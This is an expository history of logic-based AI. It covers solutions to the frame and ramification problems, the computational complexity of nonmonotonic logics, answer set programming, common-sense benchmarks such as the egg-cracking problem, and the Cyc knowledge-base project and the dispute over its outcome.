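Pollock put a similar asymmetry into OSCAR, his program for defeasible reasoning. In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, a known cause provides an undercutting defeater for the assumption that a fact persists. The shot undercuts the argument that Fred stays alive, but nothing similarly undercuts the argument that the gun stays loaded. Pollock believed this was the first fully general solution implemented.

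### Successor-state axioms

Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert avoided defaults by listing the actions that could explain each kind of change, rather than the facts each action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot that does one thing at a time can stop holding a box only by putting it down or dropping it. If the robot walks across the room with the box, it is still holding it afterward, because walking is neither of those actions. Schubert calls such statements *explanation-closure axioms*. There are usually far fewer of them than frame axioms, because few actions change any given fact, while each action leaves many facts unchanged.

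In 1991 Reiter combined the effects on each fluent, and the assumption that there are no others, in a single *successor-state axiom*. It states that a fluent is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false. For the shooting story, the axioms are

∀a ∀s (Holds(Loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ Holds(Loaded, s))
∀a ∀s (Holds(Alive, Result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(Alive, s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Holds(Loaded, s)))

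As in Hanks and McDermott's version, firing the gun doesn't empty it. We also need to state that loading, waiting and shooting are different actions. The gun is loaded in S₁ because someone loaded it, and it is loaded in S₂ because it was loaded in S₁. Fred is still alive in S₂, since neither loading nor waiting is shooting. He is dead in S₃. All this follows in classical logic, without comparing models.

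The axioms also give the right answer in the murder mystery. By the second axiom, waiting can't kill Fred, so he was already dead after the shot. He was alive before it, so the gun was loaded.

A domain with 100 fluents has 100 successor-state axioms. If each of 100 actions changes two fluents, these axioms describe 200 effects and replace the 9,800 frame axioms. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes Reiter's solution as the turning point after a period of very complex methods that still missed some intended conclusions.

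A default remains, because whoever writes the axioms has to assume that she has listed every cause. If she later adds an action that unloads the gun, the first axiom implies that the action has no effect, so she must change the axiom. Defaults were supposed to make such editing unnecessary. Often a program can do it for her, because, as Lifschitz explains, a mechanical procedure can generate the extra axioms when the descriptions of effects have a suitably simple form. The conclusions are then nonmonotonic in the original descriptions, although each proof is classical.

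Successor-state axioms also don't specify how a program can use them efficiently. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the *representational* frame problem from the *inferential* one, and the axioms solve only the first. A program that carries 100 facts through 50 actions by applying an axiom to each fact at each step needs 5,000 applications, even if almost nothing changes. The planning program STRIPS had avoided this by updating only the facts that an action was known to affect. Schubert showed that explanation closure can justify this shortcut in ordinary logic.

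### Indirect effects

Actions also have indirect effects. Someone who walks into a room, for example, brings her shirt with her. The *ramification problem* is how to represent these effects without stating them separately for every action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives Fangzhen Lin's example of a suitcase with two locks, which is open exactly when both locks are open. The left lock is already open, so when we open the right one, we expect the suitcase to open. But by the law of inertia, the suitcase should stay closed and the left lock should stay open, and they can't both do so. If we only minimise change, there are two solutions, one in which the suitcase opens and one in which the left lock snaps shut.

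With a successor-state axiom, we can list opening either lock while the other is open as a way to open the suitcase. This is easy for a suitcase, but in a complicated machine one switch may affect many components through long chains of connections, and we would have to trace every chain in advance. Lifschitz reports that the designers of a program for the Space Shuttle's manoeuvring system chose Reiter's frame default for this reason. They could describe a switch's direct effects and let other rules supply the indirect ones.

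Those other rules also need a direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that a car's engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead. In classical logic, this is equivalent to a rule that the battery is dead whenever the engine fails to run with the ignition on. A mechanic needs the second version to diagnose a fault. But if we use it to predict the effect of turning the key, one possible outcome is that turning the key kills the battery and the engine stays off.

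Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz designed a language in which such laws work in one direction only. If we include only the first version of the law, the language correctly predicts that the car starts. If we add the second, which is equally true, the wrong prediction of a dead battery returns. Turner therefore introduced an operator for "it is caused that". Turning the ignition causes the engine to run when the battery is good, but it doesn't cause the battery to die when the engine is off. According to the encyclopedia, his solution is an improvement but not fully satisfactory, because his logic still seems to permit causal statements that can be reversed.

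### What was refuted and what was solved

Hanks and McDermott showed that a default which sounds right in English can fail to give the intended conclusions when written in a nonmonotonic logic. Their example used only one default, three actions and two fluents. The failure was one of correctness, not computing time. Nobody had noticed it in McCarthy's axioms for moving and painting blocks, although Lifschitz says they had unintended models of the same kind.

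Their stronger claim, that the logics could not represent such reasoning at all, was wrong about default logic. Reiter's default works if an author writes the effects of actions as one-way rules. But the author has to know to do this, and an ordinary implication looks just as natural.

Researchers have solved the technical frame problem for a large class of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved", and Delgrande and colleagues count work on it among the major milestones of knowledge representation. But the basic situation calculus covers only part of everyday action. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that it omits how long actions take, simultaneous actions, continuous change, and events that the author hasn't named. Later systems relax many of these limits, but each extension needs care. For example, if a robot can walk and drop a box at the same time,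 we can't infer from its walking that it is still holding the box.

The episode also changed how researchers tested their theories. They collected small stories, among them the Stolen Car, the Hiding Turkey and the Stockholm Delivery, each meant to expose a particular mistake. Erik Sandewall systematically tested a range of temporal logics against a large set of such stories. This was better than relying on one example, but the people who wrote the stories still knew in advance what the answers should be.

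Most of these theories also treat persistence as all or nothing. Hanks and McDermott admitted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. Or suppose a parked car has one chance in a thousand of being stolen on any night. After a thousand nights, the chance that it is still there is about 37 per cent, but by the law of inertia we should still expect to find it. In *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, the AI researcher David Poole predicted a revolution in the field when it had to consider uncertainty explicitly.

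## The computing cost of defaults, and the part that became practical

Even when a set of defaults gives the right answers, a program has to compute them. Researchers at first expected defaults to make the computation faster. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), described a table with three cubes and two pyramids on it. Most of what we know about such a scene is negative: no block supports itself, no block rests on a pyramid, and the third cube doesn't support the second. A classical theorem prover must store and reason with all these facts. Under the closed-world assumption, a program can store just five facts about what rests on what, look for a proof that the third cube supports the second, and answer "no" when it finds none.

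Terry Winograd had similar hopes for robots, writing in 1980 that a robot with common sense would begin a car journey by walking to where it expects the car to be, instead of standing still to consider all the ways the car might have gone. Crawford and Etherington (1993), in *Efficient non-monotonic reasoning apparatus and methods*, a patent application for AT&T, recall these hopes and observe that the formal theories turned out to be intractable. They attribute most of the computation to checking that a default is consistent with the program's other beliefs. Three years later, they wrote in *Toward efficient default reasoning* that the amount of computation required had dramatically limited the use of formal methods on real problems involving defaults.

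### Why a default costs more than a deduction

A program can stop as soon as it finds a classical proof, but to draw a conclusion by default it must also establish that the opposite can't be proved from the theory. This is quick for Reiter's blocks, where there are only five facts to search, but with richer sentences the search may never end.

First-order logic is *semi-decidable*. A program can list all possible proofs, so it will eventually find a proof of any sentence that follows from the premises. If a sentence doesn't follow, the program may run forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can avoid this in every case.

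First-order default logic is not even semi-decidable. To see why, take any first-order sentence φ and a new statement c that doesn't occur in it. Let W be empty, and let the only default be

⊤ : φ / c

This theory has one extension, which contains c exactly when φ is consistent. Suppose a program could list all the conclusions of any default theory. We could run it alongside a theorem prover that looks for a contradiction in φ. If φ is consistent, the program would eventually list c, and if φ is inconsistent, the theorem prover would eventually find the contradiction. Together they would decide whether any first-order sentence is consistent, which Church and Turing proved impossible. Reiter had already warned in 1978 that there may be no algorithm for telling whether a default applies.

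Circumscription has the same trouble because it belongs to second-order logic. Suppose we state that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, which is also a number. We add that 0 is not a successor, that different things have different successors, and the usual equations for addition and multiplication. If we circumscribe "number", the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every true statement of arithmetic about these numbers follows, and by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem no program can list all of those statements.

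Restricting the language doesn't always make nonmonotonic reasoning tractable. Description logics are fragments of first-order logic for defining classes and relations, and are generally designed to be decidable. *The Complexity of Circumscription in Description Logic* (Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter, 2014) adds circumscription to several of them. When relations as well as classes can be minimised or fixed, reasoning takes at least exponential time in the easiest cases and is undecidable in others.

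### The second level of the polynomial hierarchy

If a theory is finite and has no variables, a program can always find the answer by trying every combination of true and false, so the remaining question is how long the program takes.

Computer scientists classify such problems partly by how hard it is to check a proposed answer. In an *NP* problem, every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Deciding whether a propositional formula is consistent is an NP problem, because a program can check in one pass that a given assignment of true and false makes the formula true. In a *coNP* problem, every "no" has such a proof. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from propositional premises is a coNP problem, because one counterexample shows that it doesn't. Every known method for the hardest problems of either kind can take exponential time.

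Even checking a proposed answer can be that hard for problems on the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*. Suppose an engineer controls some of the switches in a power network, and faults may open or close the others. Deciding whether some combination of switches and faults leaves the lights on is an NP problem. Deciding whether she can set her switches so that the lights stay on *whatever* faults occur is a second-level problem, because checking a proposed setting means ruling out every combination of faults that might defeat it. Problems of this kind, where we must decide whether some choice works against every response, form the class Σ₂ᵖ. The class Π₂ᵖ covers problems of deciding whether every choice has a successful response.

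Thomas and Vollmer, in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), give a short construction that turns any problem like the engineer's into an autoepistemic theory. For each switch x that she controls, we add the premise Lx ↔ x, so the agent can either believe that the switch is on, which makes it on, or not believe it, which makes it off. We add no premises about the faults. Finally, we add Lψ, where ψ is a formula stating when the lights are on. The agent can believe ψ only if ψ follows from its beliefs about the engineer's switches, so ψ must hold whatever the faults are. The theory therefore has a stable expansion exactly when a safe setting exists, and a program that finds expansions quickly could also solve her problem quickly.

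In 1992 Georg Gottlob placed default logic and autoepistemic logic on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Propositional Circumscription and Extended Closed-World Reasoning Are PI-P2-Complete* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1993) did the same for circumscription. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

| Logic (without variables) | Question | Difficulty |
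|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Does the sentence follow? | coNP-complete |
| System P | Does the conditional follow? | coNP-complete |
| Default logic, autoepistemic logic | Is there an acceptable set of beliefs? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Default logic, autoepistemic logic | Is the sentence in at least one? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Default logic, autoepistemic logic | Is the sentence in all of them? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
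| Circumscription | Is the sentence true in all minimal models? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The logics based on normality need less computation. Inference in System P is no harder than classical inference, and rational closure can be computed with a series of classical consistency checks. To rank n defaults, we test every remaining default in each round and discard at least one, so we need at most n(n + 1)/2 checks, or 465 for 30 defaults. A single check may be slow, but the program never has to compare rival extensions. One drawback of rational closure is the drowning problem.

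In Reiter's logic, a default theory about 30 unrelated people who are both Quakers and Republicans has 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) extensions. A program that examined a million extensions a second would need about 18 minutes. For 60 people it would need about 36,500 years.

The problem is easier than it looks from these numbers, because whether one of these people is a pacifist has no bearing on the others, and a program can settle each case separately. Long computations are harder to avoid when facts connect the cases. Suppose the same people sit on committees of three, and every committee must include both a pacifist and a non-pacifist. Each choice now restricts others, and every known method for checking whether all the committees can meet this condition may take exponential time.

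### Saying less, or checking less

One way to make reasoning faster is to use a less expressive language. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that correct reasoning becomes much harder as a language becomes more expressive, and that many differences between existing systems came from this trade-off. Brachman and Levesque (2005) single out incomplete knowledge as a cause. If we have 30 pairs of equations and know only that one equation in each pair is true, we may have to solve about a billion systems of equations. Languages that allow efficient reasoning, such as Horn clauses and ordinary linear equations, avoid this because they can't express that one thing or another is true without specifying which.

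This compromise has worked well for classification. Delgrande and colleagues describe how description-logic programs help maintain SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 350,000 concepts, used in more than 80 countries. But SNOMED CT's classes follow strict definitions, without the many exceptions that common-sense reasoning involves.

Restricting a default logic in the same way tends to defeat its purpose. Thomas and Vollmer report that a default theory without negation has at most one extension, and that a program can find it quickly if the theory also avoids "or". But without negation we can't state that penguins don't fly, and no two defaults can conflict. Deciding whether an extension exists is NP-complete even if we allow only single statements and their negations. Crawford and Etherington wrote in 1993 that nobody had yet produced convincing examples of useful theories in the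 fast fragments.

Crawford and Etherington proposed a less thorough consistency check. To test whether "Tweety flies" is consistent with a theory, a program can look for any sentence that could be used to show that something doesn't fly. If there is none, and the theory itself is consistent, then "Tweety flies" is consistent with it. This takes time proportional to the size of the theory. But the test nearly always fails in a large theory, since people usually write "birds fly" as a default because they know of birds that don't. They therefore applied the test only to a small *context* of currently relevant sentences. If penguins are not in the context, the program concludes that Tweety flies, and it withdraws the conclusion if further reasoning brings penguins in.

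This is close to how Sarah reasoned about the mall, and it keeps Winograd's robot moving. However, the conclusions now depend on which sentences the program puts in the context, which the default theory doesn't specify. Bar-Hillel had already raised this problem of choosing the relevant sentences.

Defenders of the original logics also replied that the complexity results describe the worst cases, and that experience suggests everyday problems are rarely that hard. This was plausible, but testing it required building programs and running them on large theories.

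### The doubts of 1989

Marek and colleagues recall that when researchers met in Toronto in 1989, no one was developing a practical AI application that required nonmonotonic reasoning. Many suspected the subject might remain a theoretical exercise. David Poole and Matt Ginsberg, among others, called loudly for working systems.

Victor Marek and Mirosław Truszczyński, at the University of Kentucky, asked two students, Elizabeth and Eric Freeman, to write a program for a simple class of rules. It worked, but only for about 20 variables. In 1992 Marek and Truszczyński began a more ambitious system, DeReS, for all of propositional default logic. They expected its main users to be researchers in common-sense reasoning.

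To measure the speed of DeReS, its developers generated steadily larger default theories from graph problems, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. DeReS was slow, partly because it had to test repeatedly which statements followed from others. But Marek and Truszczyński noticed that combinatorial problems were easy to express as default theories, and that each extension of such a theory was a complete solution to the problem.

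### Negation as failure

A simpler kind of rule was already in use. In Prolog, a programmer can write

flies(X) ← bird(X), not abnormal(X)

To show that Tweety flies, Prolog tries to prove that Tweety is abnormal. If the attempt fails, Prolog treats "not abnormal(Tweety)" as true. This is *negation as failure*, the closed-world assumption applied during a proof. Reiter pointed out in 1978 that it is a default and not classical negation. He thought it explained many of the advantages people saw in programming languages over theorem provers.

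Its meaning was unclear when rules depended on each other's failure:

monday ← not tuesday
tuesday ← not monday

Suppose one Prolog rule puts a meeting on Monday unless it can be proved to be on Tuesday, and another puts it on Tuesday unless it can be proved to be on Monday. Asked whether the meeting is on Monday, Prolog never finishes, because it tries to prove Tuesday, which requires trying to prove Monday again. Reiter considered a theory of this form in 1978. Applying either rule blocks the other, so the conclusions depend on which is applied first. He called such behaviour "clearly unacceptable" and wanted every default theory to have one set of conclusions. For a decade, logicians looked for a single intended model of every such program, but they had to restrict the programs or add a third truth value to get one.

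In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published a definition that accepts several models. To test a set S of statements, we

1. delete every rule with a condition "not c" where c is in S;
2. delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules;
3. derive everything we can from the rules that are left.

If the result is exactly S, then S is a *stable model*. This is Reiter's test for an extension, applied to rules built from single statements. A rule "a ← b, not c" corresponds to the default b : ¬c / a.

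As an example, take the two rules about the meeting and add that if it is on Tuesday, someone has to book a room:

book ← tuesday

| Guess | Rules left | What follows | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | monday; tuesday; book ← tuesday | monday, tuesday, book | No |
| monday | monday; book ← tuesday | monday | Yes |
| tuesday | tuesday; book ← tuesday | tuesday, book | No |
| tuesday, book | tuesday; book ← tuesday | tuesday, book | Yes |
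| monday, tuesday, book | book ← tuesday | Nothing | No |

The other three guesses also fail. The program has two stable models, one for each possible day, and the order of the rules does not affect them.

Now suppose that Ann has to attend and is away on Monday. We can exclude Monday with the rule

clash ← monday, not clash

This is a conditional version of the self-defeating default ⊤ : a / ¬a. Because it has a condition, it eliminates only the guesses that contain monday, and the Tuesday model remains. Programmers now write it as "← monday".

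### Answer set programming

In *answer set programming*, some rules generate the possible solutions and others remove those that break a requirement. To colour a map of ten countries with three colours, Marek and Truszczyński's method uses 30 defaults, one for each pairing of country and colour, which gives the country that colour unless it has another. These produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, colourings. For each border and each colour, a further default eliminates the colourings in which both neighbours have that colour. The remaining extensions are the correct colourings. Marek and colleagues observed that multiple belief sets, once considered a flaw, had become useful.

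Stable models also take less computation to find than Reiter's extensions. Ilkka Niemelä, in Helsinki, separated two sources of this computation, classical reasoning and resolving conflicts between rules. When rules contain only single statements, a program can work out what follows from a guess in time proportional to the length of the rules. Conflicts still make the search hard, and Marek and Truszczyński proved that deciding whether a stable model exists is NP-complete. The problem is therefore one complexity level below full default logic and at the same level as propositional satisfiability, for which programmers were developing fast search methods.

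In 1995 Niemelä and his student Patrik Simons released smodels, which could handle a few thousand variable-free rules. Users found generating those rules tedious, so the Helsinki group soon divided the work into two stages that most later systems also use.

A *grounder* first replaces the variables with names. The programmer of the map can write one general rule:

← border(X, Y), colour(X, C), colour(Y, C)

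With ten countries and three colours, this has 300 possible instances. If the map has 20 borders, listed once each, the grounder needs to keep only 60 of them.

A *solver* then looks for stable models. It guesses whether a statement is true, works out the consequences, and goes back to change a guess when it reaches a contradiction. Newer solvers also record the cause of each contradiction so that they don't repeat it. This technique comes from programs for propositional satisfiability. The answer set solver clasp can also handle satisfiability problems, and it won one track of the 2009 competition for satisfiability programs.

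Grounding can become the bottleneck. A rule with three variables ranging over 1,000 objects has up to a billion instances, and the grounder may not be able to discard most of them. Delgrande and colleagues report that grounding takes a significant part of the total time in some applications. Some newer systems keep the grounded program as small as they can, and others use *lazy grounding*, which creates instances only when the solver needs them.

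An early use of answer set programming was product configuration, in which a program selects compatible components that meet a customer's requirements. Work on this in Helsinki led to a company, Variantum. Other programs advised Space Shuttle controllers, repaired faulty workflows of web services, reconstructed evolutionary trees and composed music. Delgrande and colleagues list recent examples that include scheduling trains and university courses, controlling robots, and assigning roommates so that no two people would both prefer each other to the roommates they have. In 2023 they described answer set programming as one of the most vibrant areas of knowledge representation, but admitted that nobody thoroughly understands why it works so well, given how hard its problems are in the worst case. Researchers have since combined its solvers with language models that translate ordinary text into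 rules.

### A different aim

This success supports the claim that worst cases can be rare in practice, at least for well-structured problems. It doesn't show that the original logics would have been fast enough for common sense, because both the language and the problems had changed. Someone drawing up a timetable can use any stable model that meets her requirements. Sarah is trying to work out whether the mall will be quiet, so she can't choose an extension just because it suits her.

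Defaults are still useful in these programs. A planner can state the law of inertia in one rule, and a configuration program can assume that a customer has no requirements beyond those on the order. Marek and colleagues say that people use answer set programming mainly where such defaults and frame axioms arise. But the programmer decides in advance which facts and exceptions the program can represent. A program that schedules trains may assume that a line is open unless it is recorded as closed. If snow can also make a line impassable, someone has to add a rule about snow. The man who discussed the missionaries and cannibals with McCarthy could suggest bridges, helicopters and leaks because he already knew about them, but people would have to supply a program with that knowledge.

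## Writing common sense down

Even a perfect logic of defaults needs someone to supply the defaults. Reiter's definition gives the consequences of "birds fly", but a person has to write that rule down, along with similar rules for boats, telephones, locked doors and everything else a program may have to reason about. Writing the few sentences about Tweety that logicians used to test their systems took minutes, but nobody knew how long it would take to write down common sense as a whole.

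### Everyday physics

Patrick Hayes, who had written the 1969 paper with McCarthy, urged researchers in his *Naive Physics Manifesto* papers to give up toy worlds and write a large formal theory of *naive physics*, which is what ordinary people know about the physical world. Johnston and Williams (2007) explain in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems* that he thought models of common sense were orders of magnitude larger than any toy world, so building them would require new methods. Drew McDermott joined the project but later withdrew.

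*Common Sense Problem Page*, by Miller and Morgenstern, collects challenges for theories of this kind. In 1997 Hayes contributed a harder version of the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, heats a branding iron until it is red-hot, or fills an earthenware crucible with a volatile poison. Before the object is used on Fred, who is a turkey in this version, something else happens to it, such as spending two years locked in a safe or going through a ten-ton stamping mill. Three objects and six possible events make 18 cases. By the law of inertia alone, the gun stays loaded, the iron hot and the crucible full, whichever event occurs. A person knows that after two years in a safe the gun is probably still loaded but the iron is cold, and no improvement to the logic would supply that knowledge.

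### Cracking an egg

The best-known problem in the collection came from Ernest Davis, also in 1997. A cook hits a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, and the shell cracks in half. She holds the egg over the bowl and pulls the halves apart, and the contents fall in with the yolk unbroken. A theory should predict this result and what happens when the details change. Miller and Morgenstern ask that a solution handle a wide range of such variants, a property McCarthy called *elaboration tolerance*, and that its central axioms be useful for other problems.

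| Change | What most people expect | Some of the knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| The egg is hard-boiled | Nothing runs out | Boiling makes an egg solid, and solids don't pour |
| The bowl is made of paper | The bowl bends and the egg stays whole | In a collision, the weaker object gives way |
| The bowl is upside down | The egg cracks but its contents run down the outside | A bowl holds liquid only if its opening faces up |
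| The cook uses a coconut | Nothing cracks | Some shells are much stronger than others |

Someone who wrote "hitting an egg against a bowl cracks it" as a default and listed these cases as exceptions would run into the qualification problem. To derive the exceptions instead, she would have to explain why the egg cracks and where its contents go, which would turn a theory of one kitchen task into a theory of materials, liquids and containers.

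Vladimir Lifschitz published a solution in 1998, Leora Morgenstern in 2001 and Murray Shanahan in 2004. Morgenstern's takes up 52 pages of the journal *Studia Logica*, according to PhilArchive. Shanahan, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, used the event calculus, a formalism for reasoning about actions and their effects. He complained that most researchers in logic-based AI produced new logics and studied their properties but made little effort to state any common sense in them.

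Morgenstern found it difficult to describe in logic how liquid flows from a cracked egg into a bowl, or how an object moves as it falls. Johnston and Williams add that logic gives little basis for choosing the better of two representations, and that theories are hard to combine when their authors simplify in different ways. Johnston and Williams instead built a simulation that represents the shell as 60 particles joined by 90 bonds, and applies short rules for persistence, momentum and gravity at each moment. When the simulated egg falls on a table, a crack spreads along the shell, although the simulation has no rule for cracks. But a simulation needs definite positions, masses and strengths, whereas a person can predict the outcome after hearing only that someone cracked an egg into a bowl.

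Davis thought that researchers could solve very few of the collected problems without simplifying them considerably. In one exception, Alice and Bob go into a closed room to plan a surprise present for their sister Carol. Even here, the obvious use of nonmonotonic logic gives bad results. Minimising events implies that nothing else happens in the two weeks before Carol's birthday, and minimising what Carol knows implies that she knows only logical truths. The problem statement lists both conclusions as weaknesses in a solution.

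### Why Lenat started Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began a much larger attempt, the Cyc project, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Many companies were then building *expert systems*, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that these programs were brittle, meaning they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, because they lacked general knowledge.

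Lenat and Shepherd give the example of a medical rule: if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule fails if the patient lies, so someone adds an exception for embarrassing conditions, then has to list those conditions and update the list as attitudes change. Lenat and Shepherd wanted to connect "asking" to general knowledge about communication and memory. Communication works only if the listener understands and the speaker wants to convey the message, and remembering works only if the memory is accurate. Cyc could generate the exceptions itself by negating these requirements: the patient misunderstood the question, didn't want to tell the truth, or misremembered.

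This was a promising answer to the qualification problem because nobody had to list the exceptions to each rule, but it didn't remove the problem entirely. Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that analysing an action in more detail can always turn up further exceptions, each less likely than the last, so a program still has to decide when to stop.

They planned to work through a one-volume encyclopedia, recording what each article said and what its author assumed readers knew. McCarthy had suggested a pair of sentences to them: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To connect the two, a reader has to know that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. Inferring that he heard of it depends on knowing that news of famous people spreads, particularly to their rivals.

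The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. The team estimated that working through them at a paragraph a day would take about 150 person-years, spread over roughly a decade. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles, because most of the general knowledge would already have been entered.

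Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave another reason for starting by hand. A program that could read would acquire knowledge quickly, but it needs knowledge to read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat planned to write about a million axioms by hand and then, from the mid-1990s, have Cyc learn by reading. He said that he and Shepherd had known they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

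By 1995 they had the million axioms, and Lenat expected the change to machine reading soon. But machine reading didn't replace the manual work. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that people still checked every axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base.

### How people wrote the assertions

At first, Cyc stored knowledge in *frames*, records with a slot for each property of a thing. Frames were awkward for relations among three things, as in "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and for beliefs about other people's wishes. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a language that contains all of first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements.

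Cyc's staff decided what to write by looking for places in ordinary texts where the author relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus give the example of someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. Before entering "horses have heads", a staff member would generalise it as far as it remained true by default, perhaps to "animals have heads", and then add that an animal normally has only one head and doesn't share it.

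Generalising saved a great deal of labour. Ten thousand kinds of living things make nearly 50 million pairs, and for almost every pair Cyc needed the fact that one is not the other, such as that a moose is not a mouse. The staff entered the standard biological classification and a single rule that two groups are assumed to have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other. This rule applies the closed-world assumption to the links between groups.

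### Arguments and contexts

Cyc originally attached a number to each assertion for its certainty. Lenat explains that nobody knew the real probabilities, and that builders of expert systems habitually adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's designers therefore made nearly every assertion true by default, and allowed further assertions that one default is less likely than another.

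To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies rules about which arguments to prefer. Suppose most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and a Spaniard lives in Vitoria. Cyc finds an argument for each language, prefers the more specific one, and concludes that he speaks mainly Basque. This is the weaker form of specificity, because some residents of Vitoria are not Spaniards.

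Cyc also assigns each assertion to one or more *contexts*, or microtheories, which record its assumptions. "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" assumes adequate light and no surgery in progress. In a context of total darkness, "you can't see anything" is true, and the two assertions don't conflict because their assumptions differ. When a new assertion contradicted an old one, software alerted the writer, who could put them in different contexts. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

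Contexts are a practical way to avoid unwanted interactions, because someone writing rules about Star Wars doesn't have to worry about contradicting Cyc's rules about real people. But most real questions involve several contexts. If P is true in one context and P implies Q in another, people have to write further rules to determine where Q holds. Lenat and Marcus call this one of the most important kinds of knowledge for Cyc to have.

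### More than a thousand reasoners

Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Cyc's designers initially looked for one fast method of reasoning in CycL, but such a method probably doesn't exist for a language that expressive. They therefore separated what Cyc knows from how it reasons, as McCarthy and Hayes had done in 1969, and wrote many special-purpose reasoners, each with its own way of storing the relevant knowledge.

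One of Cyc's special reasoners handles relations that form chains. To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and beyond. The reasoner stores all the results in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Another solves sets of linear equations, and a third balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

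The staff kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They turned it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect Lenat reported was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

This is strong evidence that general deduction was the wrong tool for a knowledge base of this size. The replacement can also miss arguments, because Cyc stops when it exceeds its time limit and compares only the arguments its reasoners have found. A default conclusion may therefore stand even when a good objection exists, because no reasoner found it in time.

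### Size and cost

| Date | Source | Knowledge base | Work and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 (forecast) | Lenat and colleagues | A one-volume encyclopedia | About 150 person-years |
| 1995 | Lenat | About 1 million axioms written by hand, 100,000 concepts | About 100 person-years |
| 2023 | Lenat and Marcus | Tens of millions of assertions written by hand | 2,000 person-years |
| 2025 | Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired* | 30 million rules | 2,000 person-years, $200 million |

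A 2001 estimate put the effort at 500 person-years and $50 million. These figures are hard to reconcile exactly. Fifty people working for 40 years would put in 2,000 person-years, but Lenat's total for 1995 implies an average of only about nine people over the first 11 years. He considered the number of axioms a poor measure of progress, since one general rule can replace a million particular ones.

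### The dispute about the outcome

The Cyc project became an independent company, Cycorp, in 1994 and won its first substantial government contract in 1996, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*. In his April 2025 history of Cyc, subtitled an obituary, Liu concludes that it failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so. He finds no evidence that it has general intelligence, and says Cycorp's secrecy and isolation made matters worse. He also argues that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other companies also offered.

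Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as able to produce arguments of a hundred steps in seconds and give the source of every fact it uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc started from statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, many of them spurious, and looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. A chain from a mutation to early osteoporosis might also predict a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the clinic also used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies in response to doctors' typed questions, and that the company selling the technology was working with banks as well.

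These uses show that Cyc could do valuable work after engineers had added knowledge about a particular subject, but not how much the millions of common-sense assertions contributed. The 1985 paper had proposed a suitable test, connecting Cyc to other programs and measuring how much they improved. Published results from such a test, with and without the common-sense knowledge, would do more to settle the dispute than either side's description of the system.

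The evidence favours Liu on the original forecasts. Cyc was supposed to start directing its own learning in the 1990s, but in 2023 Lenat conceded that its knowledge was often too narrow or shallow, its English too poor and its reasoning too slow. In 1995 he had also predicted that language understanding and machine learning would probably never scale up without something like Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, note that other methods have since made great progress on many of the tasks he had in mind, including machine translation, speech understanding and correcting grammar.

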